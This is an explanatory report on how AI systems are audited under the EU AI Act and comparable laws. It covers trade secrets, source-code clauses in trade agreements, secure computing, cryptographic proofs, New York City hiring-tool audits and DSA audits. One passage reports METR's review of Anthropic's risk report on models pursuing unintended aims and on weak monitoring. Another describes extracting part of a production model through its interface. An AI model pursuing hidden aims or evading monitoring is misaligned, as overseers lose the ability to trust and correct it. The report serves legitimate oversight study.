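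Audits of procedures can also reveal things that a product test would miss. A test of the face-identification system measures its error rate on one version and one set of images, but it doesn't show what the company does when a police force reports a false match. An auditor could pick 30 complaints at random and follow each one from the first email to the final decision. If the company mishandles 10% of complaints, the auditor has about a 96% chance of finding at least one such case, since 1 − 0.9³⁰ is about 0.96. This works only if the company recorded all its complaints and the auditor chose the sample.

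Annex VII covers both the company and the product, but it makes repeat tests of the product optional. A notified body could therefore spend years checking a company's procedures without testing whether the product still matched its technical documentation.

### The breast implants that passed inspection

Medical device law once had the same weakness. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants in many countries. EU law required a notified body to assess PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland to do it. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the company several times, always with advance notice.

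PIP's approved design used medical-grade silicone, but the company filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that employees hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The French regulator discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in March 2010.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, for €40,000. PIP was insolvent by then. Schmitt argued that TÜV Rheinland could have uncovered the fraud by reading PIP's delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court whether the law had required TÜV Rheinland to check those records.

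In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), the EU Court ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But they had to act with due care, and to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations if there was evidence that a device might not comply.

The Court accepted that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages from them to national law. Schmitt lost her case in Germany in June 2017 because the courts had found no warning signs that should have made TÜV Rheinland investigate further. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women with PIP implants.

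Under the EU Court's rule, notified bodies do not have to treat every client as a suspected fraudster. But an auditor may then wait for a warning sign before opening the records most likely to contain one, such as PIP's invoices, which could have provided the warning in that case.

#### What medical device law changed

EU lawmakers adopted the Medical Devices Regulation in April 2017, two months after the judgment. They had started work on it years earlier, after the scandal. The old directive already required the notified body to inspect the manufacturer's premises before approving its quality system, but left later checks largely to the body's discretion. For manufacturers that have their quality system assessed, Annex IX of the regulation makes these checks compulsory:

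- The notified body carries out a surveillance audit at least once a year.
- It makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years and tests a sample of devices.
- For devices in the highest risk class, such as breast implants, it also checks, where appropriate, whether the quantities of materials match the number of finished devices.

The last of these checks is close to what Schmitt said TÜV Rheinland should have done.

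#### The AI Act mostly follows the older model

Point 5 of Annex VII to the AI Act looks more like the directive that governed PIP than the regulation that replaced it. Both require periodic audits without setting an interval, and both make the manufacturer or provider supply the information the notified body needs. But the directive also required an inspection before approval and expressly allowed unannounced visits, and Annex VII mentions neither. The provider of the face-identification system could agree to such visits in its contract with a notified body, but the Act does not require this.

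Software that detects tumours faces stricter audits because its assessment follows medical device law and includes the AI requirements. If the manufacturer's quality system is assessed under Annex IX of that law, the notified body must make unannounced visits. A company that sells face identification to the police would not face this requirement, though a false match can lead police to detain an innocent person.

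A surprise visit may be less valuable at a software company because it can change access to a file in seconds, whereas the breast implant maker PIP had to hide containers of silicone. But software leaves dated traces in many places, and a company that wanted to deceive an auditor would have to make them all consistent.

Invoices can also help an auditor check a company's claims. Suppose the face-identification company states in its file that contractors checked the labels on 200,000 photographs, but it paid them for only 20,000. Or suppose it reports that it retrained its model in March to correct a bias, but its cloud provider's bill shows almost no computing that month. Either discrepancy could have an innocent explanation, such as work done by the company's own staff or on its own machines, but an auditor should ask for it.

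Annex VII lets a notified body request invoices and computing records if they are necessary for its audit. But if the EU Court followed its reasoning in *Schmitt*, the body would probably have no general duty to request them unless it saw a warning sign. The Act could remove the doubt by requiring the body to check a sample of them against the technical documentation, which would take little time compared with a full assessment.

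### What Anthropic's unpublished examples changed

Evidence from AI companies about the value of internal records is still scarce, but one voluntary review provides an example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined part of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. In the report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models might pursue aims it did not intend.

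METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* drew on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Even with the extra material, METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic mainly claimed. METR based this mostly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

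METR's review of Anthropic was not a conformity assessment, and a review of one company cannot establish how often unpublished records would change an auditor's mind. Anthropic cooperated voluntarily, but a company with more to hide could refuse such a review. It would risk fines if it refused a binding request from the AI Office about a system the office supervises. Even with the withheld examples, METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

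## What may a company keep secret from an auditor?

A company can let an auditor see a secret without letting the auditor publish it. Anthropic, for example, let METR's reviewers read examples that it left out of its published report. Under the AI Act, the hiring tool's provider can rarely withhold information from a market surveillance authority by calling it a trade secret, but it can usually expect the authority to keep the information confidential. The law is less clear when a notified body wants to inspect a model's internals.

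### What counts as a trade secret

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) protects information that meets three conditions:

- People who normally work with this kind of information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Companies do not register trade secrets, so nobody checks these conditions until there is a dispute.

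The hiring tool's parameters would probably qualify as trade secrets if the provider kept them on its own servers and limited which employees could copy them. A rival that got hold of them could offer the same ranking without paying for the training. The parameters of an open model do not qualify, because anyone can download them. Unpublished source code can be a trade secret too, and copyright protects it.

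Training data can qualify as a trade secret even if every item is public, because the directive also covers information that is secret as a collection or in its precise arrangement. A developer might train a model on ordinary web pages and keep secret which pages it chose and how it filtered them. The hiring tool's past job applications were never public, but the secret may belong to the client firms that supplied them.

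An embarrassing test result is a harder case. If the provider finds that women score four points lower than similar men, it may want to hide this from its customers, but it is doubtful that the directive protects a secret whose value lies in avoiding bad publicity. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers hesitate to give auditors deep access partly because a poor assessment could damage their reputation.

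The directive also lets people observe, study and test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless a valid legal duty forbids it. A researcher who sends pairs of CVs to the hiring tool and records the scores does not steal a trade secret, though the tool's terms of service might prohibit the test.

### Seeing a secret and publishing it

Under the directive, acquiring a trade secret is lawful if EU or national law requires or allows it. The AI Act gives authorities a right to the training data, so the hiring tool's provider cannot withhold the data just because they are secret.

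Once a company has disclosed trade secrets, including source code, Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep them confidential. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it against cyberattacks, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

The deletion rule can make later checks harder. If an authority investigates the hiring tool in 2029 and receives a new complaint in 2032, it may have to ask for the same training data again, which the provider has no general duty to keep.

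Stricter rules apply when a police force develops its own system. The technical documentation must stay on police premises, and only authority staff with the right security clearance may see it or a copy.

Article 78 does not prevent authorities from warning the public. An authority could announce that the hiring tool ranks women too low and order the provider to correct it, without publishing the parameters. The article also preserves the directive's exceptions, one of which covers people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. An assessor who found that a provider had invented its test results might rely on that exception, but at personal risk, because a court would decide only later whether it applied.

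Confidentiality makes it harder to check the auditor. If a notified body approves the face-identification system after a lenient test, a university cannot repeat the test without the images, and the police force sees only the certificate. An authority could have a second team repeat the test under the same duty of confidentiality.

### Can a provider refuse to open its model?

A notified body may ask for a model and its parameters only as a last resort. Even then, point 4.5 of Annex VII (European Commission online edition) makes its access "subject to existing Union law" on intellectual property and trade secrets. No court has explained what this condition adds.

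The face-identification company could argue that the clause lets it refuse access to the parameters because they are a trade secret. It could add that the rule on training data has no such clause and that Article 78 already requires confidentiality, so the clause must do more than require confidentiality again.

The notified body could answer that the clause only governs how it handles the model. For example, it must not copy more than it needs or use what it learns to help another client. This reading is more convincing because "existing Union law" includes the directive's rule that people may acquire a secret when EU law allows it, as point 4.5 does. If companies could veto access, the right of access would also be almost useless, because nearly every company that keeps its parameters to itself could claim that they are secret.

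A compromise is also possible, in which the notified body gets the access it needs but the provider can insist on the method that reveals the least, such as running the body's test on the provider's own servers. Annex VII contains no procedure for this, so the two sides would have to negotiate, and the provider would know that it might not get its certificate if they failed.

If the face-identification company uses another developer's model, the secret belongs to that developer. The company may have promised to keep it confidential, or may have no copy of the parameters to show the auditor.

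### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The Court of Justice has decided a related question about credit scores. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit too weak. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy limited what it had to explain.

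The Court ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the customer could demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to the customer's data. The company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, but sending a complicated formula would not be enough.

Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, rather than decide for itself what to withhold. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case. National law may not set a general rule that excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

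This reasoning supports access by market surveillance authorities. A data protection authority can examine a secret scoring method to decide how much one customer may learn about it, so it would be strange if an authority with an express right of access under the AI Act could not examine a similar method to check whether it is lawful. But the Court was interpreting the GDPR and did not consider the AI Act's conditions for access to source code.

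The ruling is less helpful to a notified body, because the Court gave the sensitive information to a public authority or a judge, not to a private assessor paid by the provider. The ruling also does not entitle researchers or customers to a model's parameters, since the Court considered a clear explanation more useful to the customer than the algorithm.

If the supermarket's recruiters rely so heavily on the hiring tool's scores that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies, the rejected applicant ranked 212th could ask how a different work history would have changed the score. One explanation would not show whether the tool disadvantages women, but a trade union that collected several hundred explanations could look for a pattern.

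### Why companies want secrecy

Companies fear that rivals will copy their work. An assessor who had studied the hiring tool's simple scoring formula could remember its main rules and later take a job with a competitor. Nobody can memorise a language model's billions of parameters, but someone with a copy of them can reuse the whole product.

Copies also make theft easier. If a notified body stored the face-identification model on its own computers, a thief could attack whichever organisation had the weaker security. A thief with the parameters could search for photographs that fool the system without sending queries that the provider might notice.

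Even access through an interface can expose part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the final layer of two OpenAI models through the company's public interface for less than $20. That layer is a small part of each model, but the method used information about output probabilities, which auditors often also want.

Training data may contain other people's private information. The job applications used to train the hiring tool include addresses, salaries and explanations for gaps in employment, which the applicants did not expect an auditor to read. Separate rules restrict the sharing of especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity labels.

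DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an association of technology companies, asked the EU to remove the Act's provisions on source code access, but lawmakers kept them. The risks of copying, theft and exposure are good reasons to control who gets a copy, but not to prevent an authority from running a test and learning the result.

### How the access rights changed during the negotiations

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers adopted the final version in 2024. The final wording adds conditions to almost every right of access.

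| Right | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body: data | Full access to training and testing data | Validation data too, but only where relevant and as far as necessary |
| Notified body: system | Source code, if necessary and on a reasoned request | Models and parameters instead of code, only after other means have failed, and subject to trade secret law |
| Authority: data | Full access to training, validation and testing data | The same data and the documentation, but only where relevant and as far as necessary |
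| Authority: system | Source code, if necessary and on a reasoned request | Source code, but checks based on data and documentation must also have been exhausted or proved insufficient |

Although the notified body's right became harder to use, it also became more valuable because the face-identification system's behaviour depends more on its parameters than on its code.

The negotiations also explain why authorities have an express right to source code, while notified bodies have an express right to parameters. The governments' version, from December 2022, kept access to source code but added the condition that other checks be exhausted first. The European Parliament's version, from June 2023, replaced source code with models and parameters and added the clause on trade secrets. The final Act follows the governments' version for authorities and Parliament's for notified bodies.

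### Did trade policy narrow the Act?

The EU had by then promised some trading partners that it would not demand source code from their companies. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, warned in a study that such promises could conflict with AI regulation. The university summarised the study in *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021), two months before the Commission proposed the Act.

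*Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs* (Irion, 2022) is a public request to the Commission's trade department for its internal legal assessments of source code clauses from 2017 to 2022. The request was partly successful. In 2023 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euractiv that documents Irion had obtained contained several requests from the trade department to the digital policy department about the draft AI Act. According to the report, a digital trade agreement had led the Commission to restrict authorities' and outside auditors' access to source code.

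*Digital Trade Agreements* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2025), a paper for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), similarly states that the trade department told negotiators the planned access would conflict with trade commitments. Jones and colleagues also write that the EU had to reduce its ambitions. Neither source independently confirms this account, because both rely on the Euractiv report and Irion is one of Jones's co-authors.

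The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* describes a separate dispute that supports part of this account. In 2023, a non-governmental organisation asked the Commission for everything its trade department had sent or received about the proposed Act. The Commission found 14 documents and at first withheld two completely and parts of two others, arguing that they dealt with a sensitive trade issue and could help the EU's negotiating partners. It released more in September 2024, after the Act's adoption.

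So the trade department was involved, and the Commission itself saw a connection with trade talks. It is less certain which words changed as a result. Documents from 2022 or earlier cannot directly explain the clauses that Parliament added in 2023, and Parliament and the governments may have had their own reasons to protect companies.

### Source code clauses in trade agreements

Governments introduced these clauses to stop other states from making foreign companies hand over their technology in return for market access. The clauses bind governments, and Jones and colleagues note that companies normally cannot invoke them. A British provider could not turn away a French inspector by citing the EU-UK agreement. Instead, the British government would have to bring a dispute against the EU.

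Each clause protects only software owned by a person or company from the other party to the agreement. The EU-Singapore agreement would therefore not restrict an audit of a German or American hiring tool unless a person or company from Singapore owned the software.

#### The EU-UK agreement

Article 207, in the agreement's title on *Digital Trade*, forbids each side to demand "the transfer of, or access to, the source code" of programs that belong to a person or company from the other side. The article leaves room for:

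- orders by courts, administrative tribunals and competition authorities
- regulators' demands under laws that protect the public safety of people online, with safeguards against disclosure
- the enforcement of intellectual property rights
- certain security measures in public procurement
- voluntary commercial arrangements.

The agreement's general exceptions can also cover certification procedures. But Article 207 does not mention conformity assessment bodies or regulators that investigate discrimination. An EU authority that wanted the source code of a British-owned hiring tool would struggle to argue that a job applicant's low ranking was a matter of public safety online. If Britain objected, the EU would probably have to rely on the general exceptions.

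#### The EU-Singapore agreement

The EU's newer agreement with Singapore is more precise. Article 11 of the Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Digital Trade* (2025) forbids either side from demanding source code "as a condition for the import, export, distribution, sale or use" of software. The agreement has been in force since 1 February 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-Singapore digital trade pact aims to curb data localisation demands*.

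Article 11(3)(a) preserves the right of regulators, police, courts and conformity assessment bodies to obtain the code for inspections and investigations, before or after the sale. They must be enforcing laws with a legitimate public policy objective and protect the code against unauthorised disclosure. A footnote refers to a list of such objectives, which includes "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence".

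Another footnote defines a conformity assessment body as a public body, or a private one that exercises powers delegated by a public body. A private notified body probably fits this definition, because a state designates it. Singapore could argue that a certifier working for a fee does not exercise delegated powers, but this objection seems weak because the agreement expressly mentions private bodies.

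#### Are the exceptions enough?

Critics think the exceptions are too uncertain to rely on. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that governments succeeded in only two of 48 attempts to use the general exceptions in the main world trade agreements on goods and services. These exceptions often require a government to prove that it chose the measure that restricts trade least. An authority that expects to lose such a dispute might never ask for the code.

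Jones and colleagues add that the agreements do not define "source code", and that computer scientists have not settled on a definition either. A trading partner could argue that the term includes a machine-learning model, its training data or even the interface through which auditors test it. The usual lists of people who may obtain code also omit private arbitrators and workers' representatives.

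BEUC, EDRi and ETUC (2025), which represent consumer groups, digital rights groups and trade unions, warned in a joint statement that under the EU's Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore, authorities might struggle to check whether hiring or credit-scoring software from that country discriminates. The European Parliament's *Report containing a motion for a non-legislative resolution* (2025) recorded similar concerns and noted that nobody had legally analysed whether the agreement was compatible with existing EU rules. Parliament nevertheless approved the agreement on 13 November 2025. On the same day, it rejected a motion to ask the Court of Justice for an opinion, according to EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings*.

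The European Commission defends the agreement in its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). It points out that regulators, conformity assessment bodies and competition authorities can still obtain source code, and that wider exceptions for privacy and security also apply. In its view, the agreement fully preserves the EU's right to regulate AI and protects small companies from being forced to transfer their technology.

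The Commission has the better argument on audits of software from Singapore under the current AI Act. Article 11(3)(a) contains no trade proportionality test, though EDRi objects that all the exceptions depend on such tests. The words "proportionate and targeted" appear only in the exception for opening up digital markets. The figure of two successes in 48 attempts concerns general exceptions, which an authority would not need here.

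The critics have a stronger case against the EU-UK agreement, because its specific exceptions do not clearly cover AI audits. They are also right that these clauses could restrict future laws. If the EU wanted to let trade unions inspect the code of hiring software, for example, Article 11(3)(a) would not clearly allow it, because unions are neither regulators nor conformity assessment bodies.

Parliament's trade committee offered the reassurance that the EU had adopted its new digital laws while similar agreements were already in force, apparently without difficulty. But that could also be because lawmakers had weakened the laws in advance to fit the agreements, as the Euractiv report described.

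The clauses may also bring less benefit than the Commission suggests. Jones and colleagues found little convincing evidence that they prevent forced transfers, since the governments known for that practice have not signed them. The United States withdrew its support for such clauses in October 2023, and New Zealand has stopped negotiating them. The EU has continued, and the Commission lists digital trade chapters with Chile, Japan, New Zealand and Indonesia and a finished agreement with South Korea. *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, warns that the text agreed with India could leave Indian regulators without the power to audit algorithms proactively.

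### How to give access without giving copies

An auditor usually needs to run tests on a model or read certain files, and can do both without taking a copy away.

| Method | What the auditor takes away | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | Outputs and test results | How the connected system behaves | Whether customers use the same system |
| On-site review | Notes and agreed results | What the files on the provider's computer contain | Whether the provider has shown all the relevant files |
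| Secure computing environment | Agreed results and a signed record | That a particular test ran on a particular model file | Whether someone tampered with the hardware, and whether customers use that model |
| Cryptographic proof | An output and a proof | That a model with a stated fingerprint produced the output | Whether the model is fair, and whether customers use it |

#### Remote interfaces and on-site review

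A remote interface is the cheapest method, and can let an auditor test the model, search its training data or read its internal calculations. But the provider can record every query and learn what the auditor suspects. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission's access rules for general-purpose models have been in force since 10 August 2026. They cover both the technical means of access and the protection of confidential information. There are no equally detailed rules for notified bodies.

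For an on-site review, the provider can put the code and training records on a computer without an internet connection and supervise what the auditor takes out of the room. This works well for exploration, because an engineer can answer questions while the auditor reads. But if another expert disputes the findings a year later, they are hard to check, because the auditor has only notes and the provider may have changed the files.

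#### Secure computing environments

Some processors can run a program in a protected area designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its contents. The provider loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads an encrypted test. The processor runs the test, releases only the results both sides agreed to, and signs a record of which program and model file it used. The auditor does not see the model's parameters, and the provider does not see the test CVs, so it cannot prepare special answers for them.

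Confidential computing slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7% and hardly affected the largest models, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024).

The weak point is the hardware. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such keys can forge the signed record. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a provider has if the test runs in its own building. It would be better to run the test in a data centre that neither side controls.

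#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For the hiring tool, it could work like this:

1. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters, which commits it to that version without revealing it.
2. The auditor sends a CV.
3. The provider returns a score, with a proof that the model with that fingerprint calculated it from that CV.
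4. The auditor's software checks the proof without seeing the parameters.

With cryptographic proofs, the auditor no longer has to trust the provider's hardware or watch its engineers, but the proofs are slow to create. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took almost 15 minutes to prove one calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters, though the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Newer methods may be faster, but many current models are much larger.

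Proving each score takes 15 minutes, so proving all 2,880 scores in the earlier test for a gender gap (1,440 men and 1,440 women) would take 720 hours, or 30 days, on one machine. The auditor can instead pick 100 scores at random after the provider has committed to all 2,880, and proving those takes 25 hours. If the provider had used a different model for 3% of the scores, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.95.

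A correct proof guarantees that the stated model calculated the score, but not that the score is fair or that the training data match the technical documentation. These proof systems also replace the model's decimal calculations with whole-number ones, so the provider has to show that the rounding does not noticeably change the scores.

The same method could help check which model customers get. The supermarket chain could save every CV and score from an ordinary month, and an authority could pick 100 scores at random and demand proofs that the model it had tested produced them. This would work only if the provider had kept that version of the model and the tool had recorded exactly what went into each calculation.

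## How deep do audits go under other laws?

If the supermarket chain used the hiring tool to fill jobs in New York City, it would probably need an independent audit of the tool every year, which the AI Act does not require. But the New York auditor could complete the audit using only a table of applicants and results, while a European authority could demand the training data and inspect the provider's offices. Some other audit laws have been in force long enough for researchers to study their effects.

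| | Who audits | What the auditor may see | What the auditor must conclude | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor, every year | Results for each sex and racial group, with no stated right to the model or training data | Ratios between groups, with no pass mark | A summary with the ratios |
| EU Digital Services Act | An independent auditor hired by the platform, every year | All relevant data and premises | Whether the platform meets each duty | The report, sometimes with parts removed |
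| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor hired by the developer, every year from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Whether the developer complies with its safety duties | A summary and a redacted report |
| White House Accord | An external auditor hired by each company | The published deadlines do not specify this | The published deadlines do not specify this | The published deadlines do not specify this |

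### New York City: comparing selection rates

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has applied in practice since July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Fines reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

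The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the earlier example, where 20% of men and 16% of women score high enough for an interview, the impact ratio for women is 16/20, or 0.80. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might lose a discrimination case.

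The calculation does not cover the training data, the model or the way recruiters review applications. A ratio of 0.80 might arise because the tool deducts points for career breaks, because it learned from biased hiring decisions, or because the men who applied had more relevant experience. An auditor may investigate further, but Cen and Alur point out that the law leaves the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

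For tools that give scores, the city's rules instead use the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can understate a gap near the top of the list. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and their scores follow bell curves of the same width. If 20% of men and 16% of women score above 70, the ratio at that level is 0.80. But about 53% of men and 47% of women score above the median, so the auditor would report a ratio of about 0.89, even though the chain's recruiters mostly interview people near the top.

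Small groups cause another problem, because a single selection can change their ratio substantially. In an example in the city's rules, an employer selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's numbers.

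#### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for the documents that the law requires. They found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The reports contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.80.

Wright and colleagues could not tell how many employers were breaking the law, a problem they called "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The supermarket chain could decide that its recruiters give more weight to the CVs than to the scores, and publish nothing. Outsiders could not tell from the chain's website how the recruiters weigh the scores. Under the AI Act, the chain's decision would not stop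 the tool from being high-risk.

Gerchick and colleagues continued the search until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

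Many ratios were also uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. For the hiring tool, suppose the auditor knows of 1,000 men, of whom 200 scored above 70, and 1,000 women, of whom 160 did. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women, the selection rate for women would lie between these limits:

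160/(1,000 + 200) = 13.3% and (160 + 200)/(1,000 + 200) = 30%

Dividing by the men's 20% gives an impact ratio between 0.67 and 1.50. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this extreme assumption to the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. That share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

Some audits did not measure the tool at all. The law allows test data when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases the auditor gave imaginary applicants random scores, which usually produces similar rates for large groups whatever the real tool does. An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, so readers may learn little about that employer's own applicants from the published ratios.

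#### Who checked the audits

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged that enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

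The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration would let officials look beyond the published table for the first time, but would not give them the model or the training data.

Colorado passed a law with broader duties for companies that use AI in important decisions, but replaced it in May 2026, before those duties took effect. The new law drops the required impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It still requires some record-keeping that could help an investigator, but Colorado's law is no longer a close comparison for audits under the EU AI Act.

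### The Digital Services Act: wide access, vague duties

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether they meet duties such as handling complaints, protecting minors and reducing "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and public health.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the platform to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and to answer the auditor's questions. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), a legal analysis, adds that this includes data about algorithms. Unlike a notified body under the AI Act, a DSA auditor does not have to exhaust other means before asking to examine a model.

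The European Commission requires a "reasonable level of assurance", which in auditing means a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor therefore needs enough evidence to support a positive conclusion and cannot simply report that it found nothing suspicious. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, unless it cannot reach a conclusion.

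KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. The overall opinion was negative for 19 of them, but auditors gave positive opinions on 79% of the individual duties and negative ones on only 6%. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform complies. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has an interest in how people see these audits.

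#### The same duty, three different tests

Large platforms must let users change how the platform recommends content to them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors tested this duty and two others in the first round of reports, from 2024.

| Platform and auditor | How the auditor tested users' control over recommendations |
|---|---|
| YouTube, EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings |
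| Facebook and Instagram, EY | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach |
| TikTok, KPMG | Reported that it lacked evidence to tell whether the settings had worked throughout the year's audit period |

KPMG's admission counted against TikTok, while the other platforms received positive conclusions. Solarova and colleagues saw this pattern more widely. Auditors who acknowledged the limits of their evidence reached less favorable conclusions than auditors who made claims without publishing supporting figures.

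The audits also differed on a rule against showing minors advertisements based on profiling. The rule applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. For Facebook, EY accepted users' stated ages. For YouTube, EY reported that the platform could tell minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but published no error rate. Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may contain more detailed tests.

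Holznagel blames much of the audits' weakness on missing criteria. EY's report on Facebook mostly repeats the law's text as the audit criterion and adds Meta's own definitions. For example, Meta defined "timely" complaint handling as handling within 72 hours. EY's contract with Meta barred EY from interpreting the law, so EY could check whether Meta met this deadline without deciding whether the deadline satisfied the law.

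Access to the algorithms did not solve this. EY inspected code and documentation for YouTube's recommendation system only to check whether the main factors matched YouTube's description on a public web page. It confirmed that they did, but gave no "form of assurance" on how YouTube designed, operated or monitored its algorithms.

#### An auditor that gave a negative opinion

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, did more to define its own criteria. For example, it used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear. It also concluded that X had failed to assess some of the risks from its recommendation system and advertising (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*).

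X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks and hired another auditor, BDO, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY and KPMG had done the same for four other platforms in the first round, reasoning that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the DSA and argues that audits matter most where a regulator already suspects a breach.

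X was free to change auditors, and some other EU laws require companies to do so regularly. But X could replace a critical auditor with one likely to say less, which illustrates the risk that the Gujarat pollution trial measured.

Auditors disagreed on how an investigation should affect the overall result. According to KPMG's analysis, X received no negative opinions on individual duties in the second round, but BDO gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram, faced with the same problem, gave no overall opinion.

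### Audits of the companies that build the most capable models

Illinois and the White House have turned to audits of AI developers. These audits examine how a company manages the dangers of its most capable models, not how customers use those models for hiring or policing. An auditor might check whether a developer tested, as promised, whether its model could help with biological weapons, but would have no reason to check whether a hiring tool built on that model ranks women lower than men.

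#### Illinois SB 315

Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. It requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Cooley (2026), these developers have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets the definition, if that is later. California and New York have similar safety laws but require no independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

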